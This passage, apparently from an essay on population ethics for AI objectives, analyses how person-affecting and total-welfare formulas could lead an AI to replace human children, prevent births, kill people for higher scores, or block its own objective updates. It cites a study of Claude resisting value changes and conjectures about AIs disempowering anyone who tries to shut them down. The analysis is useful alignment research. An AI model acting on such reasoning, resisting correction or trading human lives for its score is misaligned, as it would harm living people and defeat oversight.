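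A more limited approach is to pair people across outcomes. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* applies this to Parfit's example of a 14-year-old girl who can have a child now or wait until she is 21. Her own wellbeing is 10 either way. A child born now would have a wellbeing of 5, and a different child born later would have 10. If the AI treats the two children as unrelated, neither choice harms anyone. If it pairs them, having the child now does 5 units of harm, so the girl should wait.

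The usual rule, as Thornley describes it, pairs each person with themselves wherever possible, then pairs as many of the remaining people as possible with someone else. Anyone left without a partner still counts as extra. This solves the depletion problem because it pairs the ten children at 20 with the ten at 80. Their loss of 600 outweighs the living people's gain of 20, so the AI conserves.

But the same rule pairs human children with artificial beings, because Meacham's pairs can include anyone whose wellbeing matters morally. When the AI compares Renewal with either outcome that contains artificial beings, the rule pairs each of the ten living people with themselves and the ten children with ten of the artificial beings. The other artificial beings are extra, so the AI ignores them.

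| Compared with Renewal | Ten living people | Ten paired successors | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession without killing | +50 | +200 | +250 |
| Killing and replacement | −400 | +200 | −200 |

An AI using this view would therefore choose Succession without killing over Renewal. The change that made it protect later generations also gives it a reason to replace human children.

Killing and replacement still loses to Renewal, because the ten living people lose 400 units in total and their children's artificial counterparts gain only 200. But it would win if the artificial beings had more than 120 units each, because their total gain over the children's 80 units each would then exceed 400. That threshold is only 50% more than a human child has, and an AI that could redesign its successors might well exceed it.

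These sums, including the threshold of 120, assume that wellbeing is additive, so that a gain to one individual can cancel an equal loss to another. If the AI counted the successors' gains at a tenth of their value, as a two-tier view might, the threshold would rise to 480. If the AI had to keep everyone now alive above a minimum level of wellbeing, it would not kill them however happy their replacements were. But neither change would save the human children, because Succession without killing requires no trade-off. Each of the ten living people gains 5 units and each paired successor gains 20, so the AI would prefer this outcome however it weighed the two groups.

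If the AI does add up wellbeing, Succession without killing wins whenever each successor has more than 75 units, even though a human child would have 80. The successors can be less happy than human children because creating them reduces living people's wellbeing less.

A developer could forbid the AI from pairing humans with artificial beings. The children would then have no counterparts in Succession without killing and would count as extra, so the AI would compare only the living people's wellbeing. It would still prefer artificial successors by 50 units.

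A wide view of this kind protects later generations from being worse off than others who could have taken their place, but pairing gives the AI no reason to keep humanity going. Last generation has nobody to pair with the children in Renewal, so the AI ignores those children and prefers Last generation by 150 units.

### Choices that depend on the menu or the order

Thornley argues that both narrow and wide views have further problems. In his basic case, we can create Amy with a wellbeing of 1 or Bobby with a wellbeing of 100. Narrow views permit either choice, while wide views require us to create Bobby.

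Thornley then adds a third option, in which both exist at 10. A narrow view has three possible responses:

- It can still permit creating Amy alone at 1. But having both at 10 would be better for Amy, would add another good life, and would leave them equally well off.
- It can permit creating both at 10. But this costs Bobby 90 units, compared with creating him alone, for the sake of one mediocre life.
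- It can permit only Bobby at 100. But then adding an option that it would be wrong to choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was previously permissible.

Thornley compares the last response to a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie rather than blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and says that in that case he will have the blueberry. A developer who tests an AI on a short list of options might therefore not learn what it would do given a longer one, even if it never chose any of the added options.

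Wide views have trouble when choices come one after another. Suppose we first decide whether to create Amy, and then whether to create Bobby, who would be better off than Amy. Person-affecting views are supposed to leave us free not to create Bobby. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, only Amy exists, an outcome that a wide view forbids us to choose when we make the choice in a single step.

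One response is to permit the result whenever it comes about in two steps, but an AI could then get around the restriction by dividing its plans into stages. Another response is to say that creating Amy was wrong because a better-off person could come later. Thornley notes that, on this view, parents would have to wait until they could give a child the best life they could ever provide. An AI that expected to design happier beings every year would keep having reason to delay human births.

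The remaining response is that once Amy exists, we must create Bobby. Suppose an AI had already helped the ten to have children at 80 and could then create artificial beings at 100. By the same reasoning, it would have to create them, other things being equal. If it had already declined to create the artificial beings, it would not be allowed to help anyone have a child at 80.

A developer who chooses a narrow view therefore risks an AI that leaves later generations a ruined world, because nobody in that world could have lived in a better one. A wide view avoids this by treating different possible people as alternatives for the same place. Artificial beings can then take the place of human children, much as they would under Shiller's principle of benefiting future generations whoever they turn out to be. On a wide view, the reason Clare should wait for the child who will live to 80 is also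 a reason for the ten to have artificial successors instead of children.

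## Can "the people alive now" be written into an objective without perverse results?

To make an AI favour living people, a programmer would need a formula that specifies whose wellbeing to add up. In the table, w(i, x) is the wellbeing that individual i has from now on if the AI carries out plan x. E(x) is the set of everyone who is alive now or comes to exist under plan x. L is the set of people alive when the AI starts, and L(t) is the set of people alive at a later time t.

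| Objective | Score for plan x | What the AI has reason to do to the set |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Σ w(i, x) for i in E(x) | Add anyone whose wellbeing is above zero |
| Average | The same sum, divided by the number in E(x) | Add anyone above the average, keep out anyone below it |
| Fixed list | Σ w(i, x) for i in L | Nothing, because no plan changes L |
| Updating list | Σ w(i, x) for i in L(t), where t is the time of the decision | Keep out newcomers who would use resources that current members need |
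| People who exist whatever the AI does | Σ w(i, x) for i in E(x) under every available plan | Nothing, but the set shrinks as the AI's options grow |
| Fixed list plus bad new lives | Σ w(i, x) for i in L, plus w(i, x) for each new person with negative wellbeing | Keep out anyone likely to have a bad life |

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) proposes an AI that averages the values people give to possible futures. The average covers the people who exist when the AI decides, not those who would exist in the future being evaluated. Otherwise the AI could raise the average by creating humans who were easier to please.

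Another weakness of the average is that it can depend on beings the AI cannot influence. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that if Z such beings have an average wellbeing of b, adding n beings with an average of a changes the overall average by n(a − b)/(n + Z). When Z is very large, the average view ranks outcomes almost exactly as a critical-level view with its threshold at b would.

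Who the AI includes in the average can decide whether the ten people in the example live. If it keeps the dead in the average, Succession without killing beats Killing and replacement by 94.5 to 90.9. If it also includes 100 animals with neutral lives, Killing and replacement wins by 47.6 to 47.3. The real number of animals is far larger. Tarsney and Thomas use a conservative figure of ten trillion past mammals, after weighting them by lifespan and brain cells. They also imagine total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy who breed quintillions of small animals with bland lives to make average utilitarians in the Milky Way act like total utilitarians.

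### An objective without a list

Economists often write social objectives that do not refer to particular people. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner model an AI's social welfare function with two adjustable parameters. One sets how strongly the function favours an equal distribution of consumption. The other, ν, sets how much population size matters: the function multiplies utility at each moment by N^ν, where N is the number of people. Doubling the population while utility stays the same leaves the result unchanged when ν is 0, multiplies it by about 1.4 when ν is 0.5, and doubles it when ν is 1. They expect the AI to create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living, if ν is 1, whereas it would prefer a small population if ν is 0.

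N is only a headcount, so the AI could replace one person with another who consumed the same amount without changing the score. The function favours the present because it multiplies utility t years from now by e^(−ρt). At the highest discount rate in the calculations, 5% a year, utility a century away has less than 1% of the weight it has today. At the lowest, 0.2%, it keeps about 82%. But the discount depends on the date, not on whose utility it is, so the first year of a baby born tomorrow counts for more than the old age of someone already alive.

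If the population grows at a steady rate n, the two preferences merge, because the headcount term has the same effect as lowering the discount rate by ν × n. Growiec and Prettner conclude that an AI whose goals matched human wellbeing in principle could still produce bad outcomes for many people, because its parameters would differ from theirs.

### People who exist whatever the AI does

A fixed list omits children who seem certain to be born. The fifth formula is meant to include them by counting everyone who would exist whichever available plan is chosen.

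Suppose parents will conceive 100 children next year, and a weak AI that runs one clinic can influence ten of the conceptions. It counts the other 90 children because they will exist under every plan it could choose. If the AI also controlled train timetables and working hours, then for each couple it would have some plan under which they had a different child, so it would count none of the 100. Having the option to delay a train is enough to exclude a child, even if the AI never uses it.

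Plans can also have several steps, so an AI that could take over the timetables next month already has a plan that changes who is conceived after that. The people already alive remain in the set, because no plan can undo their existence. For an AI that can influence every conception, the formula is therefore the same as a fixed list, and it protects future children only if the AI is too weak to affect them much.

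*Infinite utility* (2021) suggests a way to slow this shrinkage. In its model, one person is born at the start of each period, and a "person at a time" is whoever is born then, just as "the next president" is whoever wins the election. The model treats people born at the same time in different futures as counterparts. An AI using this idea could count "the child born in period 12" without knowing which child that would be, so changing a timetable would make no difference. But if the AI could also leave period 12 without a birth, that place would exist under only some plans, so the formula would exclude it. An artificial being could also fill the place unless the designer reserved it for humans.

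### What happens when the list updates

A seemingly simpler option is to keep updating the list, so that the AI looks after whoever is alive, including children born later. The AI's incentives then depend on when the program changes the list. If it drops the dead while comparing possible futures, the AI again has an incentive to kill people with low wellbeing. Hibbard points out that removing people only after they have actually died would avoid this incentive, but would be inconsistent with maximising expected utility. Hibbard therefore keeps the dead on the list with a value of zero.

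Births produce a similar inconsistency. Suppose the AI has resources that can provide 120 units of wellbeing, no matter who uses them or when. Ten people are alive, and ten children will be born in year 30. The AI knows that its list will then grow to 20 people, and that it will share whatever is left equally among them.

| What the AI does before year 30 | Units for the ten | Units for the children |
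|---|---|---|
| Saves everything | 60 | 60 |
| Spends half on the ten | 90 | 30 |
| Spends everything on the ten | 120 | 0 |
| Prevents the births | 120 | No children |
| Blocks the update | 120 | 0 |

The AI's present objective counts only the ten people alive now, so by that measure saving everything would lose 60 units. The AI therefore has a reason to empty the store before the children arrive. It would even turn down an investment that raised the store from 120 units to 230 by year 30, because the ten would get only 115 of them.

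Some spending, such as care in old age, has to wait. If the AI could not spend early, preventing the births would be worth up to 60 units to the people on its list. It would prevent them even if childlessness made those people 50 units less happy, since they would still have 70 units instead of 60. The updating rule, which designers added for the children's benefit, gives the AI more reason to prevent the births than a fixed list would. A fixed-list AI could let the children be born and give them only as much as their parents' happiness required, while the updating-list AI expects to give them equal shares.

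Blocking the update might be easier still. Growiec and Prettner argue that an AI will naturally resist any change to its values, because the change would work against the values it currently optimises for. They cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues that observed this behaviour in Anthropic's model Claude. The AI might not even have to alter its program, because if the update added only people who were conscious at that moment, the AI could make sure the children were asleep.

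Hibbard thinks updates are necessary despite the inconsistency, because human values will change and nobody would want the present world run by the prejudices of past centuries. In Hibbard's design, the program redefines the objective periodically, whether or not the current objective favours the change. Between updates, the AI could plan as if its list were permanent. It would then save for the ten people's old age and, in year 30, share those savings with the children.

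This works only if the AI doesn't use what it knows about its own program. But Hibbard also assumes that advanced AI will predict the world better than people do, and such an AI would probably notice that its own later decisions are part of that world.

An updating list is also vulnerable to what other people create. Shulman and Bostrom note that the complications of person-affecting views disappear once super-beneficiaries exist. Suppose a company created the 90 artificial beings in Succession without killing before the AI could stop it. If the list were open to artificial beings, the AI would add them at the next update. It would then let the ten people die if their resources could give each of the 90 more than 5 extra units.

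### Why new people cannot simply be neutral

A designer might instead want the AI to be neutral about new people, neither seeking nor opposing their existence. In *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Rabinowicz quotes Broome's description of this intuition from *Weighing Lives*: "We do not think that just a single level of wellbeing is neutral." Adding someone at a wellbeing level of 60 seems neutral, and so does adding someone at 100. The following outcomes show why this intuition is hard to put into a formula.

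| Outcome | The ten living people | One new being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 each | Never exists |
| B | 50 each | 60 |
| C | 50 each | 100 |
| D | 50 each | −100 |
| E | 49 each | 100 |

Hong's case of Super Siri shows that "neutral" cannot mean that adding the new being is exactly as good as not adding it. If it did, A would be as good as both B and C, although C is better than B. Adding a being can therefore be exactly as good as not adding it at no more than one level of wellbeing. According to the review of *Weighing Lives* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Broome's own theory has a single "neutral level for adding a life". An AI with that theory would have a reason to create anyone above that level, so it would not be neutral in the way the designer wanted.

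A fixed-list AI gives A, B and C the same score, 500, and avoids contradiction only because it does not rank C above B. It also gives 500 to D, in which the new being suffers terribly. The sixth formula corrects this by lowering D's score to 400, but it still scores B and C equally. An AI using it would reduce a child's wellbeing from 80 to zero if this gave anyone on the list an extra hundredth of a unit.

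Perhaps "neutral" means instead that A and B are incomparable. The example can illustrate a further objection Broome makes to this reading. E is better than B if we add up wellbeing, because the same eleven individuals have 590 units in E and 560 in B. So if E were worse than A, B would be worse still. But B only adds a new being to A, which is supposed to be neutral. E therefore cannot be worse than A, even though every living person is worse off in E and the only gain is a neutral addition.

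Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out real losses. Harvard's *John Broome, “Weighing Lives”*, a report of a talk, describes the worry that it would "swallow up" our assessments of any policy that affects population. Broome thought this was probably a reason to reject the intuition. In the example, the same argument could excuse killing. If the AI killed all ten people and created one being at 600, the total would be higher than in B, so the argument implies that this outcome would not be worse than A.

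*Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) replies that the intuition can be defended if we interpret it correctly. Even so, if a range of new lives is neutral, some outcomes must be unranked relative to each other, but an AI that gives every outcome a single score ranks them all.

### What the impossibility theorems show

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have such a score. The argument rests on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of the simplest can be illustrated with four populations:

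- P has 10 people at 100.
- Q has 10 people at 110 and 990 people at 1.
- R has 1,000 people at 3.
- S has 1,000 people at 4.

Four principles seem compelling. Q is at least as good as P, because it improves the lives of the original ten and the people it adds have lives worth living. R is at least as good as Q, because equality matters and the badly off group in Q is so large. S is better than R, because everyone in S is better off. P is at least as good as S, because some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. Together, these principles imply that P is better than itself.

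An AI that scores every outcome has to violate at least one of them. A total maximiser ranks S above P, because S contains 4,000 units of wellbeing and P contains 1,000. An average maximiser ranks Q below P, because the average falls from 100 to about 2. A fixed-list AI whose list contains the ten people in P ranks Q above R, because those ten have 1,100 units between them in Q and 30 in R.

The theorem does not show which principle to give up, that impersonal objectives are better than person-affecting ones, or that an AI that violates one of the principles will do anything terrible. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of the available answers into an AI while people disagree so much, but that is a political and ethical judgement, not part of the proof. Learning the objective from human feedback does not avoid the theorem if the result is still a complete ranking, and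 pooling the preferences of existing people may build in a person-affecting view.

Eckersley proposes making the AI uncertain about its objective, and proves how uncertain it would have to be. If the AI leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, at least two of the four comparisons above must be uncertain, because any three would determine the fourth. The AI could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one principle, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle with n comparisons, at least one probability of violation must be 1/n or more.

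These results do not determine what an uncertain AI should do. It could do nothing, ask for human supervision, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. Eckersley accepts that none of these is ideal. If the AI could not rank Killing and replacement against Renewal and chose between them at random, it would kill the ten people half the time, so asking for supervision first would be much safer.

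Eckersley also offers two conjectures. The first is that a powerful AI that is certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that an uncertain AI will not, unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. If the second conjecture is true, uncertainty could protect living people even without a solution to population ethics. But the exception is large, because people who tried to shut the AI down would threaten nearly every objective it thought it might have.

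### Copies, uploads and faster minds

All the person-affecting formulas assume that the AI can tell whether a future individual is someone on its list. Thornley challenges this with a version of a thought experiment by Parfit. In it, surgeons divide Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness continues uninterrupted in each.

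| Outcome | Anna before any split | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Split | 80 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

If Lefty and Righty are both new people, a fixed-list AI gives Split A only 70 and chooses No Split. But splitting seems good for Anna. If only the left half of her brain survived, she would apparently go on living as Lefty and have 170 units in total. It is hard to see how the right half's survival could make her worse off. The AI also has no basis for counting only Lefty or only Righty as Anna, since the two halves could be alike in every relevant way.

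Counting each of them at half weight gives the right answer for Split A, which again scores 170. But Split C then scores only 70 (10 + 30 + 30), so the AI chooses No Split. Thornley argues that this is a mistake. Split B is better for Anna than No Split, since it would give her 100 even if only Lefty existed. Split C is better for her than Split B, because it is more equal and has a higher total. So Split C should also be better for her than No Split.

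The remaining option is to count both in full, but then the AI can raise its score by splitting people. In what Thornley calls Repugnant Fission, it divides everyone so many times that each resulting life is barely worth living. In Last generation, the ten people have 550 units between them. If the AI split each of them into 1,000 people with 1 unit each, the total would be 10,000. The AI would then be acting on the total view, even though nobody new had joined the list.

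Brain surgery like Anna's is rare, but copying would be routine for minds that run as software. Suppose the ten could upload their minds, and one of them was content with very little. If copies counted as the original, the AI might run 1,000 copies of that person at 30 units each, for a total of 30,000. It would let the other nine die if their resources could support more copies.

If copies did not count as the original people, uploading could be a kind of death. The AI would refuse to upload a dying patient who asked for it, because it would treat the patient's wellbeing as ending with their body, and it would stop counting anyone who uploaded anyway. If copies did count, the AI could scan everyone, destroy their bodies and record no deaths. Thornley has some sympathy for the view that we can only stipulate answers to such questions about identity, not discover them, in which case the programmer's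 definition would determine whether the AI had killed everyone.

One compromise is to make all the copies of a person share that person's weight, much as Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to divide their vote among the copies. Sharing the weight would stop the AI from raising its score just by making more copies, but it could lead the AI to increase suffering. Thornley imagines that Lefty will exist alone with a wellbeing of −100 unless Anna arranges for Righty to exist too, in which case Lefty falls to −180 and Righty has −10. The average rises from −100 to −95, although Lefty suffers much more and Righty's life is bad as well.

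Even if copying were banned, an AI with a fixed list could turn people on the list into super-beneficiaries, because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, people who already exist could also gain from running faster as digital minds. Suppose one person's share of the resources provides 55 units of wellbeing for a biological human or 200 for an upload. If seven of the ten people on the list agree to upload and three refuse, respecting their choices gives a total of 1,565. Letting the three die and using their shares to run the other seven faster gives 2,000. Maximizing the total would favor letting them die, unless the objective also guaranteed everyone on the list a minimum level of wellbeing.

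### Who is alive when the AI starts?

The list also needs a rule for people at the beginning and end of life. If it includes fetuses, then in a dangerous pregnancy the AI would save a fetus with 80 units of life ahead rather than a mother with 40. If it leaves fetuses out, the AI has no reason to protect them from a drug that would disable them for life, except the effect on their parents and other people on the list.

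Grey argues that people can consistently believe both that future generations have a claim to a decent life and that women should have unrestricted access to abortion, if our obligations to the future are impersonal but subject to "retroactive person-affecting constraints". One way to apply this to the list would be to count harm before birth only if the child is later born. A child born with 60 units of wellbeing when 80 were possible would then add 20 units of harm, while a pregnancy that ended would add none. An AI with only this rule about fetuses would have a reason to end any pregnancy it had mismanaged.

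People in comas raise a different problem. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, considers measuring the harm of death by the good life a person loses, as in Hilda's case. On this measure, a patient with a 20% chance of recovering to enjoy 40 more units would lose 8 units in expectation by dying. A patient who will never wake would lose nothing, so a place on the list would not protect them. A designer who counted only conscious people would leave out both patients, along with everyone asleep or under anaesthetic when the AI started.

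Some people have also arranged to be frozen after death, hoping that future medicine can revive them. If the list excludes them, the AI can switch off the freezers whenever it needs the electricity, and it has no more reason to revive them than to create strangers. If the list includes them, they could outweigh the living. A 1% chance of revival to a very long life worth 10,000 units has an expected value of 100, almost twice what any of the ten can have in Last generation. The AI might then take resources from living people to keep the freezers running.

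Hibbard suggests that at each update, a consensus of the current members should decide who counts as human, so that new kinds of beings could join. This could settle cases that no programmer had foreseen, but Hibbard acknowledges the risk of trusting collective judgement, noting that slavery persisted in the United States for most of a century after its constitution established a democracy. Members would also have a stake in the decision. If ten members shared 120 units, admitting ten newcomers would reduce each current member's share from 12 units to 6. Parents would presumably vote for their own children anyway, but the AI would have a reason to persuade them not to.

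## How much risk would an AI accept on behalf of the people alive now?

An AI that counts only the ten living people would never knowingly choose Killing and replacement, which gives them nothing. But it might choose a plan that would probably kill them all. Suppose a treatment had a 10% chance of raising each person's remaining wellbeing to 1,000 and a 90% chance of killing all ten. The expected total is 10% of 10,000, or 1,000, compared with 550 in Last generation, so an AI that maximises the expected total would give them the treatment.

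Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people should launch a superintelligence under a person-affecting standard, which counts only the interests of those who already exist. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might cure ageing or might kill everyone. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

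### Forty years or 1,400

The simplest version of the choice is to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person alive has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

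(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

A launch would raise the average remaining lifespan whenever its chance of killing everyone is below about 97%. Even if that chance were 90%, the average would rise from 40 years to 140.

The limit depends heavily on how much life a success would add. If people could expect 60 more years after a successful launch instead of 1,400, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to about 33%. The general condition also allows for changes in the quality of life:

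x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life after the launch were twice as good, the 33% limit would rise to 67%, and the 97% limit to almost 99%.

These figures assume that a failed launch kills everyone. Some critics of the paper think it could instead leave people alive under a cruel ruler, human or artificial. If every failure led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a success would be good, the limit would drop from 97% to just under 49%.

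### How long to wait

People could also launch later, when research has made the AI safer. The cost of waiting is that some of those alive now will die first. Bostrom models this by letting the risk fall by a fixed percentage, g, each year. With r = −ln(1 − g), life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

or immediately if the risk is already lower than that. At this level, the benefit of a little more safety no longer outweighs the chance of dying before the launch. If people care less about years further in the future, their yearly discount rate is added to the bottom of the fraction, which lowers the acceptable risk.

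The table applies these formulas to a launch that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone today.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay, no discounting | Risk at launch | Best delay, 3% discounting | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% | 15 years | 23% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% | 11 years | 15% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% | 4 years | 3% |

Without discounting, the best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because a short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly, and waiting gains too little if it hardly improves. Discounting usually lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a success would add. But if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait, because waiting postpones the better life. If risk falls by 5% a year and the discount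 rate is 3%, doubling the quality of life after the launch shortens the best delay from 15 years to about six.

The remaining risks are very large. In the 5% row without discounting, about a fifth of the people alive now would die during the nine-year wait, and the AI would then accept a 32% chance of killing the rest.

Bostrom's more detailed model lets the rate of safety progress change over time. Until someone builds a system capable of superintelligence, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once they have it, they can examine it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the safety work. Bostrom therefore expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown. In many of the scenarios, the best policy is what the paper calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then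 pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

The length of the pause can also depend on safety tests. In one version, the developers start by considering seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk from 50% to 40%. A pass would lower the developers' estimate to 24%, and a failure would raise it to 64%. They would launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures.

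Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might push research into military projects or less cooperative countries, or turn into a permanent ban. A breakthrough against ageing would strengthen the case for waiting. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does today.

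Bostrom's models leave out what he calls "arcane" considerations, including the moral status of digital minds, whether we live in a simulation, and infinite ethics. He also defers the impersonal perspective to later work, so neither the human children nor the artificial beings in the ten-person example would count. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In an online discussion of the paper, he added that he would not argue that the person-affecting standard is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view.

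### Killing 97% of people for certain

In a footnote, Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. One critic replied with a plan that would kill 97% of people for certain and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average life expectancy is 42 years, the same as for a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. Under both plans, it is higher than the 40 years people have now.

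Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous. The critic argues that the gamble is even worse if we care at all about future generations, because the killing would leave three per cent of eight billion people alive. Those 240 million would be enough to continue the species, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are equally good by some measure. And choosing the survivors by lottery would give everyone the same chance of surviving but very unequal lives, which matters to people who care about equality of outcomes.

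These replies are reasonable, but they appeal to principles that an AI maximising expected wellbeing would not have. In the ten-person example, killing nine people to give the tenth 1,000 units has the same expected total as the risky treatment, so the AI would be indifferent between the two. It would prefer either one to leaving all ten people at 55 units each. It would accept the certain deaths for the same reason that it would sacrifice one living person to benefit the others.

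### Whose remaining years?

The best launch date depends on how many years a person has left to live. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year. By the same formula, people with about ten years left would do best with an immediate launch, while those with 60 years left would do best with a delay of about 15 years. The nine-year delay in the table is based on an average life expectancy, so it is too long for the first group and too short for the second.

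Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and thinks that giving extra weight to worse-off people would usually favour an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose, and many of them cannot wait for a safer opportunity. The conclusion changes if people gain little from living beyond about 70. A successful launch would then offer less benefit, and the young, who have not yet had their 70 years, would have the most to lose. Bostrom doubts that people would gain so little, because a successful superintelligence could remove the illness and loneliness that old age now brings. Even now, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

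The people on a fixed list get older, whereas the basic model assumes that the yearly chance of dying before the launch stays constant. When the people on the list have only about ten years left on average, the AI would accept a 66% risk of killing everyone, assuming the same 5% yearly progress. By then, the world would include many young adults born after the list closed, and the AI would risk their lives without counting them.

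An updating list would include them. One critic worried that it might also postpone the launch forever, because if each year's population prefers to wait three years, the launch will always be three years away. This doesn't follow from the basic model. The formula gives a level of risk at which to launch, and that level stays the same as long as life expectancy and the rate of progress do, so a year later the remaining wait would be two years. But Bostrom says the delay could become indefinite in another way, if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy and each new group prefers to wait for decades.

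### What people would agree to

Several critics objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They argued that people also want the world to continue, and that many would not trade a familiar world for one transformed by superintelligence, however long they could live in it. Bostrom thinks that people's concern for relatives, including parents' wishes for their children, may have effects on launch timing that roughly cancel out. Grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people might accept an earlier launch for their parents' sake.

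This argument covers only relatives who are already alive. Another critic tested the effect of a fairly modest concern for later generations by changing the model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who comes after them. With a 50% starting risk and 5% yearly progress, this would lengthen the best delay from nine years to about 22 and cut the risk of extinction at launch from 32% to 16%.

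The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström grants that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. An AI that overruled them because it predicted they would gain on average would be extremely paternalistic. But an AI with a fixed-list objective would have no reason to ask for their consent, unless asking affected their wellbeing.

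Häggström also criticizes the paper's disclaimer that it adopts only a person-affecting perspective, calling it "a kind of deniability clause". He argues that Bostrom is responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the rest for later, although a premature launch could prevent it from being written. Responding to similar complaints in the online discussion, Bostrom said that philosophers routinely work out what follows from positions they do not fully accept, and that several of his earlier papers did so for the impersonal perspective.

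### Speed or safety

One of those papers, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that reducing extinction risk matters far more than speed. Bostrom estimates that every second of delay in colonising our galactic supercluster loses about 10²⁹ potential human lives, if computers can support human minds. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. On the total view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

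Bostrom already recognised in the same paper that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to compromise. He reasoned that if nobody alive now would survive to enjoy the resources of other galaxies, people would lose about 40 years of life on average in a sudden extinction. If some of them might survive that long, they would have much more to lose from extinction, but also much more to gain from faster medical progress. The 2026 models quantify this second possibility.

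*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept even more. Better safety techniques might therefore fail to reduce the danger, because such actors could respond by launching sooner.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, argues that the usual case for delay depends on a third standard, the survival of the human species. The table summarises his comparison.

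| Standard | Would it be a great loss if AIs killed and replaced humanity? | Is it worth delaying advanced AI for safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | Unclear, because the AIs might flourish | Unclear |
| Survival of the human species | Yes | Yes, if the risk is more than negligible |
| Interests of existing people | Yes, because they would die | Probably not, if the risk is below about one in three |

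Barnett argues that an AI takeover, unlike an asteroid strike, could leave behind a flourishing civilisation, which on the total view would preserve most of the value in Bostrom's 2003 calculation. He thinks someone who cared about the human species for its own sake could accept a 100-year delay in curing ageing, and the billions of deaths it would cause, to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

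Barnett is right that the 2003 argument does not automatically apply to AI, but a total maximiser would not necessarily be roughly neutral about delay. So much is at stake that even a slight difference in value between an AI civilisation and a human one matters. If an AI civilisation would be 99.9% as valuable as a human one, avoiding one percentage point of takeover risk would still be worth a delay of about 10,000 years. If it would be slightly more valuable, a total maximiser would prefer the takeover. One reply to Barnett was that waiting keeps both options open, because humans could still hand the future to AIs later. Barnett answered that this assumes humans would choose well, which he doubts.

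### Limiting the gamble

A fixed-list objective could make an AI more cautious by giving each additional year of life less value than the one before. Most people seem to value their lives this way. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even with a small bonus for winning. Bostrom represents this by raising the amount of life to a power below 1, typically 0.74, a figure based on studies in health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so a coin flip between doubling it and losing it is worth less than keeping it as it is.

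This rules out the coin flip but not most of the gambles discussed here, because a prize of 1,400 years is so large that moderate caution makes little difference. With a power of 0.74, the 97% limit falls only to about 93%, and with a power of 0.5 (a square root), it falls to 83%.

It also matters where the formula applies the square root. The table shows the three plans for the ten people.

| Plan | Expected total | Square root of each person's wellbeing, then add | Add, then take the square root |
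|---|---|---|---|
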